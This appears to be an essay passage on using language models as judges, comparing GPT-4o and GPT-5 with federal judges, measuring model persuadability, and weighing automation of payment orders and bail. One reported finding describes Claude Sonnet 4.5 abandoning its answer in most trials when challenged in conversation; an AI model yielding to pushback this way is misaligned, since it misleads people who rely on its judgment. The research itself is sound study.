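Payment orders don't involve the hard part of judging. *Judge AI*, by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, tests how a language model handles that part by reusing an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The case was a war crimes appeal, modelled on a real one, about a general who had supplied an army that attacked civilians. The issue was whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes.

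The experiment varied the precedent, which was legally relevant, and the defendant's character, which was designed to be legally irrelevant. Some judges received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and the others received one that favoured reversing it. The defendant was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation after the war or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal.

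GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, decided each of the four versions of the case 25 times. It upheld convictions about 22 percentage points less often when the precedent favoured reversal, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges' decisions varied significantly with the defendant's character but not with the precedent. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent was against him. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time and the judges did so about 40% of the time. Three judges also gave reasons that supported the opposite of their own ruling, which GPT-4o never did.

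Only 31 judges took part, and they had just an hour. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage, because the trial judgment was too long for it to process and it had to work from its own summary.

Because a war crimes appeal is unusual work for a judge, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a more ordinary dispute that researchers had earlier put to 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving. Her pain and suffering are worth $750,000, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

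In half of the versions, the court sits in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In the other half, it sits in South Dakota, which has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which person was more sympathetic, which made eight versions. GPT-5 decided each one 25 times.

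The totals below come from the counts that Posner and Saran report.

| | Judges who chose the expected law | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming rule | 10 of 13 | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota standard | 22 of 48 | 100 of 100 |
| Both | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 |

Sympathy had no significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5. A perfect score over 200 runs is impressive, but the runs repeatedly tested one model on eight versions of one dispute, with the facts already found, so they aren't equivalent to 200 separate cases.

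Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's 100%, but the other models scored lower: Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 only 50% each. The results were less clear in the war crimes experiment. Of 14 further runs with different models and settings, 12 came out closer to the law students than to the judges. But Gemini 3 Pro was further from both groups than GPT-4o had been, so a model that is closer to the students than to the judges may still differ considerably from the students. Newer models are now in use, and they may well follow rules at least as reliably.

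### When a judge departs from the rule

Posner and Saran resist reading the table as 100% accuracy against 52%, partly because they doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. Under that standard, judges consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there. Another judge might disagree with that ruling without calling it lawless. Since 48 of the 61 judges applied South Dakota's standard, the judges' 52% depends heavily on those disputed answers. Wyoming gives a fairer comparison, but with 10 right answers out of 13, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 95%.

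Still, many of the judges' departures were plain mistakes, not wise discretion. Of the 26 judges who went against the expected result in South Dakota, 14 considered where the parties lived after the accident, although the doctrine is based on where they lived when it happened. GPT-4o often made the same mistake.

Some of the other judges may have been trying to do justice. The law required the Kansas cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but they applied it in 31%. A judge who has just read about the plaintiff's scars may dislike a rule that takes away two-thirds of her compensation. Both Wyoming judges who wrongly avoided the cap openly invoked a public-policy exception. The sample is too small to establish the pattern, but it fits the legal realists' long-standing argument that judges bend rules for moral and practical reasons and that the law is often better for it. Formalists reply that judges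 who do this make law without authority.

The realists have some support from Kansas, whose Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment. GPT-5 faithfully applied a rule that the state's own court had rejected. But that court changed the law in public, for reasons that anyone could read and criticise. A judge who avoids the cap by misidentifying where somebody lives helps one plaintiff but leaves the rule in place for the next. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's character influenced the judges, but none of them mentioned sympathy in their reasons, so a losing party would have had nothing to appeal against. A departure from the rule should count as judgment when the judge admits to it.

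*Judge AI* also argues against treating the model as the better judge on the grounds that GPT-4o decided much as law students did, and if that makes it better than the judges, the students must be better judges too. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the experiments tested only the application of a precedent to agreed facts. Students may do that well and still be very bad at running a hearing or deciding whom to believe.

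A strictly rule-following model poses a practical difficulty for a court because no rule fits every case it covers. Telling the model to be flexible may not help. When Posner and Saran instructed GPT-4o to decide the war crimes appeal as a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction and used the language of realism to explain why the precedent was good. They can imagine AI resolving low-stakes disputes where the rules apply mechanically, with human judges able to review the results. Those judges would need the power to make exceptions as well as to correct misapplied rules.

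### Whether the better advocate wins

In both experiments, the researchers prepared the arguments given to the model. In real cases, the parties write their own, and some write better than others. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much this difference matters.

The study used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. Then 20 model set-ups acted as judge, some using the same models as the advocates and others using different ones. In each trial, the judge model received the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates.

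Because the advocates were randomly assigned to sides, each should win half the time if the quality of the argument makes no difference. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as how far an advocate's win rate is from one half. For two advocates with m₁ and m₂ wins in n trials, it is |m₁ − m₂|/2n. If one wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other 25, the result is 50/200, or 0.25.

Every judge model could be persuaded to some extent. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge model. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

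A low persuadability score isn't necessarily good, because a model that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one will also split its decisions evenly. Suttle and Lillis checked for this by presenting the same two arguments in the opposite order. This changed the winner in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest rate, and in 58% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, the highest. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had looked like one of the least persuadable judges. Even an 11% rate would be hard to explain to a litigant who lost because of the order of the arguments.

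Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* quotes Suttle's concern that a persuadable judge, human or artificial, favours whoever can afford the best advocate. With AI advocates, the difference may be only which chatbot each side used, so a kitchen fitter could gain an advantage over his customer by paying for a newer one. But the experiment included no human judges, so it can't show that language models are easier to persuade than people. It also used only hard appeals, where a good argument should have some influence. Two law graduates who compared the arguments agreed on which was stronger in only 100 of 180 pairs, which suggests that the strength of an argument is partly a matter of taste.

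Suttle and Lillis gave some models a single argument against the answer they had first reached. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic, changed its answer in 11% of trials when it was given the facts and the argument afresh, but in 55% when the argument came as a reply to its own earlier answer. Under partial automation, a judge who tests a recommendation by arguing with the chatbot may therefore get it to agree without having the better argument. It would be safer to start a new conversation and put the case for each side neutrally.

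### Why a brief review looks fair

People tend to see a decision by a machine as less fair than the same decision by a judge. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that this had more to do with doubts about the machine's accuracy and thoroughness than about whether it had let people have their say. If so, people might accept more automation once they saw good evidence that it worked.

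Adding a human reviewer is a quicker way to win acceptance. In two experiments by Chen and colleagues (2026), 7,651 participants read about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions and rated their fairness. The decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. According to a seminar description of the study, the researchers also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief.

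The algorithm alone scored lower than the human. On average, adding human review closed the gap completely, even when the review was brief. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting danger "human-washing". A court could attach a token reviewer to a flawed program, and most people would find the arrangement about as fair as a human judge. Public distrust normally gives a court some reason to improve a bad system, and a quick signature removes that reason. The study measured impressions of procedures described on paper, and people who had just lost a case might examine the review more closely. Still, its findings do not justify superficial review. If nobody has time to check the output properly, the court should say that software made the order. The debtor then at least knows that no one has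 looked at the claim and that objecting is worthwhile.

### A right to a human judge

UN Special Rapporteur Margaret Satterthwaite regards access to a human judge as essential. According to the news site 150sec, she argues that software cannot replace an impartial judge, just as it cannot replace a defendant's lawyer. She also wants states to consider, before adopting AI, whether other solutions would be less risky.

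Judicial independence is the best reason for a right to a human judge. A minister can't tell a judge how to decide a case, and replacing judges takes years. Whoever controls a model's instructions could change thousands of decisions in an afternoon, and the parties might never notice. A human judge can also recognize when a rule gives a bad result, and can be asked to explain the decision in open court. Posner and Saran add that voters have some influence over who becomes a judge, and doubt that people would accept judgment by a machine they had no influence over.

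Whether Germany's payment orders violate the right of access to a judge depends on what "access" means. They violate it in millions of cases if a human judge must decide every case, but probably don't if the right only requires that anyone who wants a judge can have one, as long as people receive the letter. The comparison with lawyers supports the second reading. People may choose to do without a lawyer, so they may also choose to do without a judge, as long as the choice is informed and they aren't penalized for refusing.

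The case for automation starts with the delays and cursory decisions that people get now. 150sec reports that more than 79,600 criminal cases were waiting in England and Wales at the end of 2025, and that the Ministry of Justice expects the number might reach 100,000 by 2028. A right to a judge does little for a small trader who goes out of business during the wait. In other cases, the human decision is already mostly a formality. Staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on a request for default judgment, so a good program might give the defendant a more careful review than a person does.

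The second argument is stronger. Where cases currently get no real review, a tested program that lets people object easily can be an improvement. Delay is a weaker argument because the longest queues are for cases that need a judge. Crown Court defendants are contesting serious charges, usually before a jury, and no automatic order could fairly decide those cases. Automation can shorten their wait only indirectly, if it frees money or staff and the government uses them for trials. If a country instead sent its poorest litigants to a machine and kept judges for those who could pay, it would shorten the queue by removing people who couldn't afford a judge.

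### The two approaches side by side

| | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Depends on what the reviewer corrects and spoils | Depends on the program and on who objects |
| Consistency | Judges still differ | High with fixed rules, less certain with language models |
| Speed | No faster than a proper review | Minutes, plus the time to object |
| Accountability | A named judge, who may not control the tool or the workload | The court, if the law makes an official answerable |
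| Reasons | The judge's own, if the judge did the thinking | The rule that applied, which is enough only for agreed facts |
| Contestability | Appeal, often on limited grounds | Free objection and a fresh start, if the defendant gets the notice |
| Scale of error | A reviewer can stop a repeated fault, or approve it repeatedly | Every similar case, until somebody notices |

An automated system that decides consistently can repeat the same error in every case. In the car accident experiment, GPT-4.1 chose the expected law every time under South Dakota's standard and never under Wyoming's rule, so all its Wyoming rulings would have been wrong. It seems to have assumed that the state where the parties lived always decides which law applies. Thirteen human judges made three mistakes between them, and a colleague or an appeal court would have had correct rulings to compare them with.

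Accountability also favors partial automation less clearly than it seems to, because the judge whose name is on the order may be the wrong person to blame. Under full automation, the law has to name someone who answers for the program, or the supplier and the court will each blame the other.

### An undisputed debt, a disputed debt and a bail decision

Suppose the fitter's customer never answers the claim. The sum is on the invoice, the interest can be calculated, and the rule about the deadline is clear, so a fixed-rule program could enter the order. The court would lose little, since staff already enter default judgments without a judge. The order should state that nobody has examined the claim. Files with a doubtful address should still go to staff, and the customer should be able to cancel the order with one free form, even after the deadline if she never received the letter. Someone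 should also read a random sample of the files, because customers who don't respond won't report errors.

The appropriate level of automation changes if the law requires the creditor to prove something before judgment. California requires this of debt buyers, and a fixed-rule program can't read 55 pages to determine whether a sworn statement supports the date of the last payment. A language model can, but it will sometimes be wrong, so a person should check the passages it relies on before the court enters judgment. Germany requires no evidence and relies on the defendant to object. Either approach is defensible, but the worst choice would be to require evidence that nobody reads and then make the judgment hard to reopen, because the defendant would have neither a review of the evidence nor an easy way to challenge the result.

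Once the customer answers that she paid £600 in cash, full automation is no longer defensible. The dispute now depends on whom to believe, and the experiments with language models did not test this, because they gave the models the facts. The fitter might also win simply because his chatbot wrote the better statement. A judge should hear both parties and decide, using software to find the bank record and the text message.

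The court could still offer them a way to avoid the wait for a hearing. If both agreed, a program could propose a figure from the documents, which would bind them only if both accepted it. Their consent would make the figure binding, as silence does with a payment order. If either refuses, the judge who hears the case shouldn't see the figure. The customer might accept £1,100 because she can't face a 41-week wait, so the court should compare accepted proposals with what judges award in similar cases. If customers without lawyers regularly accept worse terms than they would have got at a hearing, the court should withdraw the offer.

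Bail decisions lack nearly all the features that make automated payment orders acceptable. A defendant's silence isn't consent to detention, and a later objection can't restore time already spent in jail. Even where the law allows risk scores, no program should order detention.

Release is different because the defendant, who has the most to lose from a mistake, is already free. A court could publish a list of minor charges for which all defendants are released with a hearing date, and a program could apply the list without calculating a risk score. Some of those defendants will miss court, as some do now. A prosecutor who thinks one of them is dangerous should have to bring the case to a judge that day, so that the side seeking detention must request the human decision.
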